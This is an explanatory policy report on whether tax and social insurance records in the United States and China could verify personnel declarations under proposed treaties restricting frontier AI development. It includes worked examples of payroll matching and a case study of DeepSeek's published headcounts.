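# Tax and social security records as evidence of AI employment, and the precedents for sharing them across borders

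## What an AI agreement would ask about people, and what employers already report

Tax and social security records show a state who earned money, from which employer, how much and over what period. Employers supply most of this information, because nearly every country with an income tax or a public pension scheme requires them to report what they pay each worker. Governments use these reports to collect tax and to work out pensions and benefits. The records matter for AI governance because some researchers want states to agree on limits to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the day, and a few of their proposals would have states keep track of the people who build it as well as the machines it runs on. Pay records are among the few pieces of evidence of a person's job that exist outside the company they work for.

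### Why track people as well as chips

Proposals for AI agreements usually start with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised processors, which are expensive, come from very few factories and use a lot of power, so inspectors have something to look for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) takes the same approach. The four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, and they regard superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, as a threat to human survival. Under their draft treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building it. The treaty would ban training runs of more than 10^24 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs).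 It would also ban keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia AI chip, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

AI also improves through better algorithms and data, and much of the research on algorithms needs very little hardware. In a June 2026 workshop paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Aaron Scher, one of the four, cites his colleague Peter Barnett's estimate of the computing power used to develop the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half took less than the equivalent of eight H100s. Scher considers a cluster of that size effectively undetectable, and it is half of what the draft treaty would let anyone own without monitoring. Chip controls alone would therefore leave much of this research untouched, so the next step is to look at the researchers themselves.

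Article IX of the draft treaty lists interviews with researchers, auditors inside high-risk organisations, and monitoring of the "employment status" of people who have worked on restricted topics or now work in neighbouring areas. In a second version, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article IX extends the monitoring to "employment status and whereabouts". Employment records can establish a person's employment status but reveal little about their whereabouts.

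The two versions also differ on who conducts the interviews and supplies the auditors. On the book's site, an international agency does both. In the longer report, the United States and China do, and Article X requires the treaty's technical body to pass everything it receives, including declarations, unfiltered to the American and Chinese verification efforts. Both efforts build on the two countries' intelligence services, so a payroll file that China gave to the technical body would end up with American intelligence, and an American file would end up with Chinese intelligence.

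Scher and colleagues cite the International Science and Technology Center as a precedent for monitoring employment. Governments set it up in 1994 to keep Soviet nuclear researchers in peaceful work. The comparison is loose because the Center helped provide the jobs and so could know about them directly, whereas an inspector under an AI treaty would have to get that information from someone else.

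Neither text explains how the monitoring would work. Scher comes a little closer, writing that states might use financial intelligence to detect chip rentals or hiring. But that is one remark in a catalogue of 28 possible mechanisms, none of which compares staff lists with payroll or tax data. He does expect an agreement to make high-risk organisations and individuals declare themselves, which is half of what such a comparison needs. He puts most faith in whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work for finding secret projects, so pay records would at best supplement those.

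### What governments have agreed to discuss

No AI agreement in force or publicly under negotiation in late November 2026 appears to ask states for data on AI staff. The most obvious candidate is the dialogue between the United States and China, which agreed at their September summit in Washington to talk about AI risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, as Mint reported in *US-China AI hotline?*. Analysts who spoke to VOA for *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a way for the two governments to notify each other about incidents, far short of comprehensive governance. One of them, Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, said each government would first need domestic rules that make AI companies report serious incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thought the September results might already be close to the most the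 relationship would allow.

The US-China talks in November added little about personnel. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. After the presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. The Reuters report of this, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention staff or inspections. Trump opposed global AI regulation on the same trip, as EconoTimes reported in *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The presidents expect to meet again in mid-December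 at the G20 summit in Miami. For now, the idea of tracking AI researchers exists only in drafts, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

### How many people

The size of the task depends almost entirely on where a treaty draws the line. Scher and colleagues count outwards from the core:

| Group | Estimate | What the estimate rests on |
|---|---|---|
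| People critical to frontier development | Hundreds | Common belief in the field; the head of Amazon's AGI lab put the number he would trust with a huge computing budget below 150 |
| Technical staff at the top AI companies | About 5,000 | Six model announcements and papers that credit 2,708 people, rounded up for companies that publish no names |
| Attendees of top AI conferences | About 70,000 | An estimate of attendance |
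| Employees of the main AI hardware companies | About 1 million | Company headcounts that add up to 896,000 |
| People with basic technical knowledge of AI | Millions to tens of millions | User numbers of an AI model-sharing site, enrolments in an online course, counts of software developers |

In his 2026 paper, Scher puts the relevant population at thousands or tens of thousands of people, with tens of thousands as a reasonable overall figure. That is tiny by a tax office's standards. The figure of 5,000 is uncertain, because companies decide whom to credit on a paper and the authors roughly doubled their count to cover companies that don't name their staff. Still, the credits are a partial staff list that the companies have already published, and an inspector could compare it with whatever a company later declares.

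### From payday to the tax office

In most countries, employers deduct income tax from wages, a practice called withholding. They usually also withhold the worker's social insurance contribution, which goes towards pensions, health cover or unemployment benefit. The employer sends both to the state, typically with a contribution of its own. With the payment, or at fixed dates afterwards, it files a wage report that lists each worker and what they were paid. Depending on the country, the report is due every payday, month, quarter or year. It identifies each worker by a number, often the taxpayer identification number that the tax office uses for that person, and the employer has its own number. Where one office collects both tax and contributions, a single filing may cover both, but elsewhere the employer files twice.

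Tax and social insurance records hold different information because they serve different purposes. The tax office needs the year's taxable pay, including bonuses, and the tax the employer has already deducted, so that it can work out what the worker still owes. The insurance office needs a long history, because a pension that starts in 2060 may depend on what somebody earned in 2026. For decades, it keeps a record of who insured the person, for which months and on what earnings. Many schemes charge contributions only up to an earnings ceiling, so a researcher on a million dollars a year can look the same as a mid-level manager in the insurance record. The tax record is usually the better source for the amount of pay, and the insurance record is often better for dates and continuity.

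Wage reporting systems are worth considering as evidence because they predate any AI rule. A lab would write a staff list specifically for inspectors, but it has to file wage reports anyway or face penalties. It also usually needs the wages on its books to deduct them from its taxable profit. Workers have their own reason to want complete records, since missing months can mean a smaller pension. All of these pressures weaken when the employer is the state, or a company acting on its orders, because the government that wants to hide the project also runs the office that holds the records.

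### Comparing a declaration with the payroll

A state or company submits a personnel declaration, which lists the people who work on frontier AI. A verifier, the body that checks whether parties keep to the agreement, compares this list with the wage reports for the same employer and period.

In an invented example, a lab declares 900 people for one quarter, and its wage reports for that quarter list 1,400. Matching by identification number finds 880 people on both lists. The lab therefore pays 520 people it did not declare, and it declared 20 people it does not pay.

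Most of the 520 will be cooks, lawyers and sales staff. Wage reports generally include little or nothing about what a person does, so the verifier needs job titles, publications or interviews to tell a recruiter from a research engineer. High pay can suggest a research role, but executives earn a lot too. If the lab has an undeclared research team, its members are among the 520, and the verifier at least has their names from the wage reports.

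The other 20 are few enough for inspectors to check by hand. Some will have left or taken unpaid leave. Others may work through a staffing agency or a subsidiary, which is then the employer of record, the legal entity that files the wage report but doesn't necessarily direct the work. The list would also include any false names, and any scientist whom a government lists at a harmless civilian institute while someone else pays them for secret work.

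How well the comparison works depends on which of Scher's three kinds of violator is cheating. It works best against established, generally law-abiding companies, such as OpenAI or DeepSeek, because they routinely file wage reports and would also have to deceive their own tax office to hide a team. It works poorly against rogue academics, because their university keeps paying them for their ordinary job whatever else they work on. Covert state projects are harder still to catch, for the reason already given, though even a state may leave a gap. If fifty known researchers disappear from a lab's payroll and appear on no other, a verifier who kept last year's reports can ask where they went.

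All of this assumes that the verifier can see the reports, but tax offices in most countries are bound by tax secrecy, a legal duty not to disclose what they hold on a taxpayer unless a statute allows it. States already share some of this information with each other. In exchange on request, one state answers another's specific question about a taxpayer or a defined group. In automatic exchange, states send each other a fixed set of records in bulk at fixed intervals.

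### When AI systems do the research

Checks on people will become less useful if AI systems take over AI research, and better records cannot prevent that. Scher argues that as long as the research needs human experts, a secret project needs both experts and computing power, and inspectors can search for either. Once AI systems can do the research, the project needs only computing power. He expects a substantial shift toward AI doing the work within several years, and thinks it may be doing a large share of it, perhaps all, by the time an agreement enters into force. Anyone can copy an AI system, and a copy is much harder to find than a person. His one consolation is that intensive monitoring of machines raises fewer legal and moral objections than intensive monitoring of people.

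The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, with an index of how much of the company's research and development Claude performs. Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?* that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but it did not run fully on its own in any area. Anthropic compiled the figures itself from its Slack messages and other internal documents, and it acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to grade AI's work carries risks, as Business Today noted in *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*.

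METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has since spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. It found that benchmark scores for the company's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as assistants, according to The Indian Express in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the redacted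 details were commercially sensitive and might help others to go faster.

AI could make payroll checks less reliable by letting a small team do the work of a large one. In informal polls and interviews, Anthropic staff who used the company's best internal model told METR that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. People are bad at judging this, and the true figure may be far lower. If it were right, a hidden team of 50 could do the work of 600, and 50 people are much easier to hide among a company's other staff. Headcount would also no longer show how much work was being done. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform, several times the roughly 5,000 researchers whom Scher and colleagues estimate for all the top companies together. Agents and researchers aren't directly comparable, but employers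 don't withhold tax for agents, whose work leaves traces in computing logs and electricity bills.

As long as people set the direction of the work, a staff list would still show who they are and whom an inspector should interview. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance the field by March 2028. Companies often miss such targets, but a treaty that took two years to negotiate, starting now, would be finished after that date.

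## United States wage reports and the studies that found researchers in them

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all American companies, so a payroll check on AI staff would matter most in the United States. American employers report their workers to the government in four ways. They report each new hire to a state office, which passes the report to the National Directory of New Hires, a federal database. Every quarter they file Form 941 with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax office, and a wage record for each worker with the state's unemployment insurance agency. After the end of each year they file a Form W-2 for each worker. These filings are a very good record of who pays whom, but they contain very little about the work people do.

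| | Form W-2 | Form 941 | State wage record | National Directory of New Hires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Yearly | Quarterly | Quarterly | At each hire, plus the quarterly state records |
| Employer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Worker's name | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pay | Worker's total for the year | Company's total for the quarter | Worker's total for the quarter | Worker's total for the quarter |
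| Start date | No | No | In some states | Yes |
| End date | No | No | In some states | No |
| Place of work | Only the state and locality that tax the pay | No | In some states | Only the employer's address |
| Occupation | Only for jobs with tips | No | In some states | No |

### The annual W-2

The W-2 gives the most complete record of pay of the four. The employer sends it to the Social Security Administration, which runs the public pension scheme and shares the data with the IRS. The form for 2026 is due on 1 February 2027, so someone who joined a secret project in January 2026 may not appear on a W-2 until 13 months later.

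The form gives three figures for the same person's wages. Box 1 is taxable pay, which includes bonuses but leaves out most of what the worker puts into a company retirement plan. Box 3 is pay that counts towards a public pension, up to $184,500 for 2026. Box 5 is pay that counts towards Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, and has no ceiling. In an example from the IRS, an employee who earns $199,750 has $184,500 in box 3 and $199,750 in box 5. Box 5 is therefore the best of the three for ranking a lab's staff by pay, because it avoids the usual problem with insurance records, that everyone above the ceiling appears to earn the same.

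The W-2 is weak evidence of when someone worked, because it has no start or end date and reports wages by the year they were paid, not the year they were earned. Wages for the last two weeks of December that are paid on 1 January go on the next year's form, so a researcher who left a lab at Christmas could easily be on its W-2s for the following year.

The IRS's Form W-2 has only one field for occupation, box 14b, which is new for 2026. Congress introduced a tax deduction for tips in 2025, and the box holds a code for the kind of tipped job. The form can therefore show that someone is a bartender rather than a waiter, but not that someone is a research scientist rather than a lawyer. The IRS also tells employers to leave "Dr." off the worker's name.

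### The quarterly Form 941

Form 941 gives a company's headcount for one pay period in the quarter, its total wages and the tax it withheld, but does not list individual workers. It is due a month after the quarter ends.

Form 941 is useful to a verifier as a check on the W-2s. According to the *Instructions for Form 941*, the IRS compares a company's four quarterly returns with its W-2 totals for the year and may contact the company if they don't agree. The IRS would probably write to a lab that left fifty people off its W-2s but still reported and paid their tax each quarter, but the comparison wouldn't catch a lab that left them off both forms.

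Line 11 of the form also gives a clue to what a company does, because small businesses use it to claim a research tax credit of up to $500,000 a year against their payroll taxes. A verifier searching for unknown AI start-ups could begin with the companies that claim the credit, though biotech firms and many others also claim it, and the big labs are too large to qualify.

### State wage records

Each US state runs its own unemployment insurance program and collects its own wage records. The Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates that state laws cover about 96% of civilian wage and salary workers. According to the Niskanen Center's *The case for enhanced wage records*, the basic record contains the worker's name, Social Security number and pay for the quarter, which the state needs to tax the employer and check benefit claims.

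Quarterly records show roughly when people joined and left a lab, even where the state doesn't ask for dates. If a name first appears on a lab's records for April to June, the person almost certainly started in the spring. The last quarter with pay is a less reliable sign of departure, because a final bonus may arrive months after the person has left.

Some states also ask for the worker's occupation, hours, place of work, or start and end dates. Strada (2023), an American education foundation, counted 21 states, plus the District of Columbia, that collected some combination of job title, pay rate and location. A state that collects only location would be in that count, so the number that record occupations is smaller.

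### The National Directory of New Hires

Congress created the directory in the 1990s to find parents who owe child support, including those who have moved to another state. According to the Administration for Children and Families, part of the federal health department, employers report each new worker to a state directory, the state forwards the report, and officials match it against child support cases. Federal law requires the report to include the name, address and identifying number of both worker and employer, and the worker's start date. Employers have at most 20 days after the hire to send it.

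No other US filing gives an exact start date for nearly everyone. The directory also gathers every state's quarterly wage records, so a researcher who moves from a university in Ohio to a company in California stays in the same database. The Congressional Research Service's *The National Directory of New Hires* cites a government estimate that about 815 million records were added in the 2023 fiscal year.

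The directory has two drawbacks for a verifier besides its lack of occupations. Employers don't report departures, so a verifier has to infer them from the wage records. The law also exempts staff of intelligence agencies if the head of the agency decides that a report could endanger the person or compromise a mission, so an AI project inside such an agency could lawfully stay out of the directory. Separately, US law limits the data to particular users and purposes.

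### The states that record occupations

Insperity's *Including SOC codes on unemployment tax returns* lists five states that require occupation codes. Alaska has required them the longest, and the Education Commission of the States' *Education and Workforce Benefits of Enhanced Wage Records* dates Alaska's enhanced records to the 1980s. Washington began requiring the codes in late 2022, Louisiana in early 2023, and South Carolina and West Virginia at the start of 2024. Oracle's *Adding Standard Occupational Classification Codes for Employees* lists the same five states plus Indiana and North Carolina. Insperity says Indiana does not require the codes, but the LMI Institute, which works on state labour market data, includes the occupation code among the items that Indiana has added, so the state may accept codes without requiring them.

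Washington is useful because Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters there. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based, is on neither list.

Even the states that ask employers for workers' occupations can't easily combine the data. Some collect codes from the federal government's Standard Occupational Classification and others collect whatever job title the employer uses, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't consider the results comparable. The Bureau does pool wage records across states, but the *State Wage Records Request Form* shows that the file a state gets back has columns for the employer, quarter, wages and industry, and none for occupation. Occupation codes also wouldn't reliably identify AI researchers. The current federal classification has an entry for computer and information research scientists but none specifically for AI, and a lab could reasonably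 classify many of its researchers as software developers.

More states may start to collect workers' occupations for reasons unrelated to AI. In June 2026 the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, published the *Modernizing Employment Data Act*, a model state law that would add the worker's occupation code, workplace ZIP code and hours to every quarterly wage record. The institute presents this as a way to judge training programmes and catch benefit fraud. If California passed such a law, a payroll check on the largest AI companies would become much easier.

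### Pay as a clue to the job

Until then, pay is the best indication of a person's role in most of these filings, and OpenAI's early years show that it can be a strong one. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits must publish an annual return, Form 990, with the pay of their leaders and best-paid staff. Journalists learned from OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2016 that it had paid Ilya Sutskever, its top researcher, more than $1.9 million. Ian Goodfellow earned more than $800,000 although he joined only in March, and Pieter Abbeel earned $425,000 after joining in June, The Independent reported. The figures included signing bonuses.

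Abbeel's case also shows why the missing dates matter. On an annual form, $425,000 for about half a year looks the same as $425,000 for a full year. Quarterly wage records would show the difference.

As a nonprofit, OpenAI couldn't offer stock options, so it had to pay in cash, and cash goes on the W-2 in the year the worker gets it. Most AI companies pay partly in shares, which can reach the W-2 much later:

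- With restricted stock units, a promise of shares in the future, the shares count as wages when the worker receives them. At a listed company such as Google or Meta this happens in regular instalments, so the W-2 gives a fair picture.
- With ordinary stock options, the right to buy shares at a fixed price, the wage is the gain on the day the worker uses the option. The employer includes it in boxes 1, 3 and 5 (subject to the pension ceiling) and repeats it in box 12 under code V.
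- With incentive stock options, which get better tax treatment, the employer doesn't report the gain as wages when the worker uses them.

Unlisted companies often add a second condition to restricted stock units, so the worker gets nothing until the company lists its shares or is bought. A hypothetical researcher with a salary of $400,000 and $6 million in such shares, earned over four years, would have $400,000 on her W-2 in each of the first three years. If the company listed in the fourth year and the share price had not changed, her W-2 for that year would show $6.4 million. Her reported wages would be hard to tell from a senior lawyer's for three years, and in the fourth, lawyers and recruiters who also hold shares would look like star researchers. A separate tax rule lets some employees of unlisted companies postpone the tax on their shares, and the employer must then report the postponed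 amount in box 12 under code HH. Otherwise, the W-2 does not show shares that a worker has yet to receive.

A company must also report the gain when a former employee exercises an ordinary stock option, so someone who left for a rival two years ago can still get a W-2 from the old lab. A verifier comparing the lab's declaration with its W-2s would then find a highly paid person missing from the declaration, for an innocent reason. Before raising an alarm, the verifier should check the W-2 for code V, which marks income from these options.

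### When another company files the wage report

A lab's wage reports cover only the people it pays as employees. If the lab hires a professor as an independent consultant, it reports her fees on Form 1099-NEC, and she is missing from its W-2s, its Form 941 and usually the state wage records. If it takes engineers from a staffing agency, the agency is the employer of record, and their W-2s carry the agency's name and number.

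Start-ups often use a professional employer organisation, a company that runs payroll and benefits for other businesses. The IRS certifies some of these organisations and generally treats a certified one as the employer for the wages it pays, so a start-up with 40 AI researchers might file no W-2s for them under its own employer number. The IRS can still identify the organisation's clients, because a certified organisation has to notify it when it starts or stops working for a client and attach a schedule to its Form 941 that divides the totals among its clients. Since 2026, anyone who files a combined Form 941 for several employers must also tick a box on it. The schedule lists amounts but not workers' names, so a verifier would need the organisation's own books to learn which workers belong to which client. Uncertified organisations have to provide the breakdown only if one of their clients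 claims the payroll tax credit for research.

Large companies split their staff among subsidiaries, each with its own employer number. Researchers who live and work abroad are usually on the payroll of a foreign subsidiary and in the records of a foreign tax office. Before comparing records, a verifier therefore needs a list of all the group's legal entities and their employer numbers, and of the agencies and payroll firms the group uses.

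OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 shows that a partnership was by then carrying on research and reimbursing the nonprofit for some of its remaining research costs. The nonprofit's total expenses for 2024 were $7.78 million, according to ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, about four times what it had paid Sutskever alone in 2016. The company had grown enormously, but its staff worked for entities that don't have to publish a Form 990. Their W-2s still went to the government, so the IRS could still see the researchers after the public no longer could.

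### Finding inventors in tax records

Economists have already searched American tax files for people who do research, on a very large scale. In *Who Becomes an Inventor in America?*, Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2017) linked patents to tax records to study how childhood affects who becomes an inventor. An earlier version, *The Lifecycle of Inventors* (2016), describes the group as everyone who applied for or received a US patent between 1996 and 2014. One of the five co-authors worked at the US Treasury.

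A patent lists its inventors' names and where they live, but not their Social Security numbers. The team looked for these inventors in tax files covering everyone who appeared on any American tax form from 1996 to 2012, about 8 billion rows of data. The files included people who had never filed a tax return but whose employer or bank had filed a form about them. The team found 86% of the inventors, about 1.2 million people, and those it found resembled the rest on the characteristics it could compare.

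The results showed that 8.3 of every 1,000 children from the richest 1% of families became inventors, against 0.85 of every 1,000 from families with below-median income. Girls and children from minorities were also much less likely to become inventors, while children who grew up around inventors were more likely to. *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?* (Bell, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) found that the top 1% of inventors received more than 22% of all inventors' income.

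The match rate is the most interesting number for an AI agreement, because it means that a tax office with only a name and a home town could find about six out of seven people. At a similar rate, the office would find about 2,330 of the 2,708 people credited on the model announcements and papers that Scher and colleagues counted, and miss about 380. The real rate could be higher, because a paper gives the author's employer, which narrows the search a lot, or lower, because it does not give the home town and some authors live abroad and file nothing in the United States.

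A more important limitation of the study is that the tax records did not show who was an inventor. The economists identified inventors from patents, then used the tax records to learn about their income and family. An AI researcher who had never published or patented anything would not have been on the starting list.

### Following AI researchers to their employers

The Industries of Ideas project uses wage records to find companies that use new technologies such as AI, by tracking where people with the relevant knowledge go to work. Statistical offices classify companies by what they sell, which works badly for this purpose because a company that uses AI may sell cars or insurance. According to Real World Data Science's *Meeting the unprecedented challenges AI poses in the labour market* (2024), the project's rationale is a remark by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer that knowledge travels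 best inside a person.

Owen-Smith (2024), a sociologist at the University of Michigan, describes a method for tracing researchers to their employers. Investigators first use publication data to establish who works in a field. They then turn to UMETRICS, a collection of university payroll and purchasing records that shows everyone paid by a research grant, including students and technicians. Finally, they look these people up in state unemployment insurance wage records to see which companies hire them. UMETRICS covers more than 535,000 grants and 864,000 employees on over 80 campuses, and about 41% of federal research spending at universities. To pick out AI researchers, investigators can compare the names with author lists from major AI conferences.

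The first pilot was in Ohio, with money from the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder. Lane (2024), an economist who helped to design it, explains that it started with people on AI and electric vehicle grants at Ohio universities and linked them to the state's records on workers, companies and education. It was then a prototype for measuring jobs, with no match rate comparable to the inventor study's 86%, and Owen-Smith considered its classifications of fields and industries underdeveloped. IRIS (2025), the Michigan institute that he directs, reports that he proposed using state data to follow AI researchers and define the AI industry by where they work. The proposal is part of the American Enterprise Institute's *New Approaches to Characterize Industries* (2025), a collection on measuring AI's effects on jobs.

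A verifier could use this method to look for undeclared labs. If a logistics company with no known AI business hired 25 conference authors within a year, the hires would appear in its wage records, and the verifier could find them without knowing their job titles or guessing their pay. The method would miss researchers who trained abroad or never held a grant, unless the verifier added them to the starting list from other sources. The verifier would also need records from more than one state, since a graduate who leaves Ohio for San Francisco drops out of the Ohio data.

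### Screening a payroll by pay

Without a list of names, a verifier could pick out likely AI staff by pay alone. How well this works depends mostly on how common AI staff are in the group, as two examples with invented numbers show.

In a hypothetical firm with 2,000 employees, 300 are AI staff. A verifier sets a pay threshold that 80% of the AI staff and 15% of the other employees exceed. It flags 240 AI staff and 255 others, mainly executives, lawyers and successful salespeople. Slightly under half of the 495 people flagged are AI staff, and the threshold misses 60 AI staff. It is still useful, because inspectors can interview 495 people far more easily than 2,000.

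Suppose the verifier applies the same test to the whole American workforce, assumed to be 150 million people, including 10,000 AI staff. It sets a higher threshold, which 80% of AI staff still exceed but only 1% of other workers do. The test flags 8,000 AI staff and about 1.5 million other people, so only about one flagged person in 190 works on AI.

The general formula is

share of flagged people who are AI staff = (h × p) / (h × p + f × (1 − p))

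where p is the proportion of AI staff in the group, h is the proportion of AI staff above the threshold, and f is the proportion of other people above it. In the firm, p is 15%. In the country it is less than 0.01%, and that swamps the improvement in f from 15% to 1%. For half of the people flagged nationwide to be AI staff, the threshold would have to let through only about one in 19,000 of the others, and no pay level does that while still catching most AI researchers.

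Looking for companies first would help. Suppose the Industries of Ideas method picked out a set of employers with 400,000 staff between them, including 9,000 of the 10,000 AI staff. Because these companies pay well, this example uses the firm's rates of 80% for AI staff and 15% for others. The threshold would flag 7,200 AI staff and 58,650 others, so about one in nine of the people flagged would be AI staff. That is too many people to interview, but few enough to check against publications and job titles.

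The 80% in these examples is probably too high. If AI researchers' pay is distributed roughly like that of the inventors Bell and colleagues studied, a few people earn a large part of the money and the rest earn much less than the famous salaries suggest. A threshold low enough to catch 80% of the researchers would also catch many more engineers and managers. A lab that knew the threshold could also avoid it by paying a hidden team ordinary salaries and promising them shares once the company lists.

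## China's published social insurance headcounts and income tax records

Chinese companies have to publish the number of people they enroll in social insurance, which American companies can keep private. Each company includes the number in the annual report it files with the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, an online public register. The register doesn't include names. Those are in the monthly returns that employers send to the tax office, and outsiders can't see these returns because China also has tax secrecy.

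### What a company must publish

The *Interim Regulations on Enterprise Information Disclosure (Revised in 2024)*, issued by China's State Council, govern the register. They cover companies that register with the market regulators, which license and supervise businesses. Between 1 January and 30 June, each company reports on the previous year. It must publish its contact details, whether it is still operating, its shareholders and what they have paid in, and its stakes in other companies. It may withhold its number of employees, revenue, profit and tax.

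Since a 2016 reform, a company's annual report has had to state how many people it insures under each social insurance scheme, such as pensions, health and unemployment. The company can withhold the total wages on which it pays contributions, and how much it has paid or still owes. It can also withhold how many people it employs, but if it insures all of them, the number insured should be close to the total.

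A verifier could divide the total wages by the headcount to get average pay, but the result would be far too low for a company full of well-paid researchers. Contributions are assessed only on wages up to three times the local average.

The State Council's regulations require approval from the secrecy or national security authorities before anyone publishes company information that involves state secrets or national security. A company with a classified AI contract could perhaps lawfully withhold its headcount on those grounds, much as American intelligence agencies can keep staff out of the National Directory of New Hires.

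The headcount is also slow to appear. A researcher who joined a company in January 2026 might not be in a published figure until the end of June 2027, almost 18 months later. Ownership data appears much faster, because regulators have 20 working days to publish registration information. In April 2026 the business database Tianyancha showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had raised his direct stake from 1% to 34%, and Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm’s Registered Capital* reported it the same day.

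### DeepSeek's 18 insured employees

DeepSeek shows how far the published headcount can be from the real workforce. The Hangzhou company grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that Liang also controls. In January 2025 an American data company that works for government clients compiled the register entries of both businesses in Exovera's *DeepSeek (深度求索)* (2025):

| Company | Insured people | Employees |
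|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou DeepSeek | 4 | Not given |
| Beijing DeepSeek | 14 | Not given |
| Zhejiang High-Flyer Asset Management | 36 | Not given |
| Ningbo High-Flyer Quant | 76 | Not given |
| Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management | Not given | 2 |

The two DeepSeek companies together insured 18 people. The same profile puts DeepSeek's research and development staff in China at 139, nearly eight times as many.

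Part of the gap may exist because the headcounts are out of date. Exovera doesn't give a year for them, but companies had until June 2025 to file their reports for 2024, so the figures probably describe the end of 2023, when DeepSeek was a small start-up less than a year old. If so, the register was correct for that date.

Some staff may also be on the payroll of an affiliate. Exovera lists Wang Miaojun as a supervisor of DeepSeek, a post that oversees a company's management, and as head of compliance at Ningbo High-Flyer Quant. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a DeepSeek model, credits a Miaojun Wang for compliance work. If they are the same person and High-Flyer pays Wang's social insurance, High-Flyer's headcount of 76 includes someone who works for DeepSeek.

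The four headcounts add up to 130, which is close to 139, probably by coincidence. High-Flyer has more than 10,000 investors and needs its own staff to manage their money.

A verifier might not connect DeepSeek to High-Flyer from shareholdings alone. In January 2025 no High-Flyer company held shares in DeepSeek directly. Its two direct shareholders were Liang and a Ningbo partnership in which he held 50.1%. However, all five companies in the table gave the same contact phone number, and the two in Hangzhou had offices in the same building complex. Exovera found more than 30 companies with links to DeepSeek, its founders or its investors. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Predicting the Next 'DeepSeek Event'*, this network was one of the signs from which analysts might have predicted DeepSeek's success.

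Profiles like Exovera's can contain mistakes. Exovera's profile lists the same tax number for Beijing DeepSeek and Ningbo High-Flyer Investment Management. That number matches neither company's registration code, although the profile notes that a company's tax number and registration code are generally the same. A verifier who used the tax number to match payroll files would treat the two companies as one employer.

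Students may account for some of the rest. Exovera describes most of the team as recent graduates or doctoral students. Chinese law generally doesn't treat a full-time student on an internship as an employee, so the company wouldn't normally pay into the employee pension scheme for them. A doctoral student could therefore work on a frontier model for a year without being counted in any employer's insured headcount.

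### Comparing the headcount with the author list

DeepSeek's technical reports name far more people than the register counts. The V4 report credits nearly 300 people in research and engineering and marks ten of them as having left, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 report shows multiple R&D staff departures* (2026). Yet outsiders estimated the company's whole workforce in 2025 at under 200, according to *DeepSeek 大徵才 人力將倍增 補齊邁向商業化各項能力* from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網.

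The ten departures barely reduce the difference. Either the company grew quickly, or the outside estimate was too low, or the list includes interns and others whom DeepSeek doesn't employ. The author list doesn't show who pays each person, so it isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. It is still a better starting point for an inspector than the figure of 18, because it gives 300 names to look up.

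The register may soon show more clearly whether the two DeepSeek companies insure most of the staff. Liu (2026) reported in *China's DeepSeek to at Least Double Workforce in Race to AGI* that DeepSeek plans to at least double the size of every department, and it was advertising 33 kinds of job in Beijing and Hangzhou. Its annual reports for 2026 are due by the end of June 2027. If they still show fewer than 20 insured people at the two companies, most of the staff must be insured elsewhere or not at all.

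### The monthly tax return

The Chinese tax office has much better information than the public register. Anyone who pays a person for work generally has to withhold income tax and file a return by the 15th of the next month. The return lists everyone they paid, including people who earned too little to owe tax, with the amount paid and the tax withheld. A lab that paid a new researcher in January would report her by mid-February, whereas an American lab could wait until the following year to report her on a W-2.

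The return also covers fees to consultants, who in the United States would be on a different form from employees. If a lab paid a professor a monthly fee, she would be on its monthly returns with everyone else. The forms for staff details have fields for education and for start and leaving dates. The ten departed authors would make a good test, since the tax office could check whether DeepSeek had reported leaving dates for them and whether another AI company now pays them.

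Tax offices in China also collect companies' social insurance contributions, so one administration can compare the people a company pays with the people it insures. A verifier with access to the files would quickly see from this comparison which affiliate employs whom.

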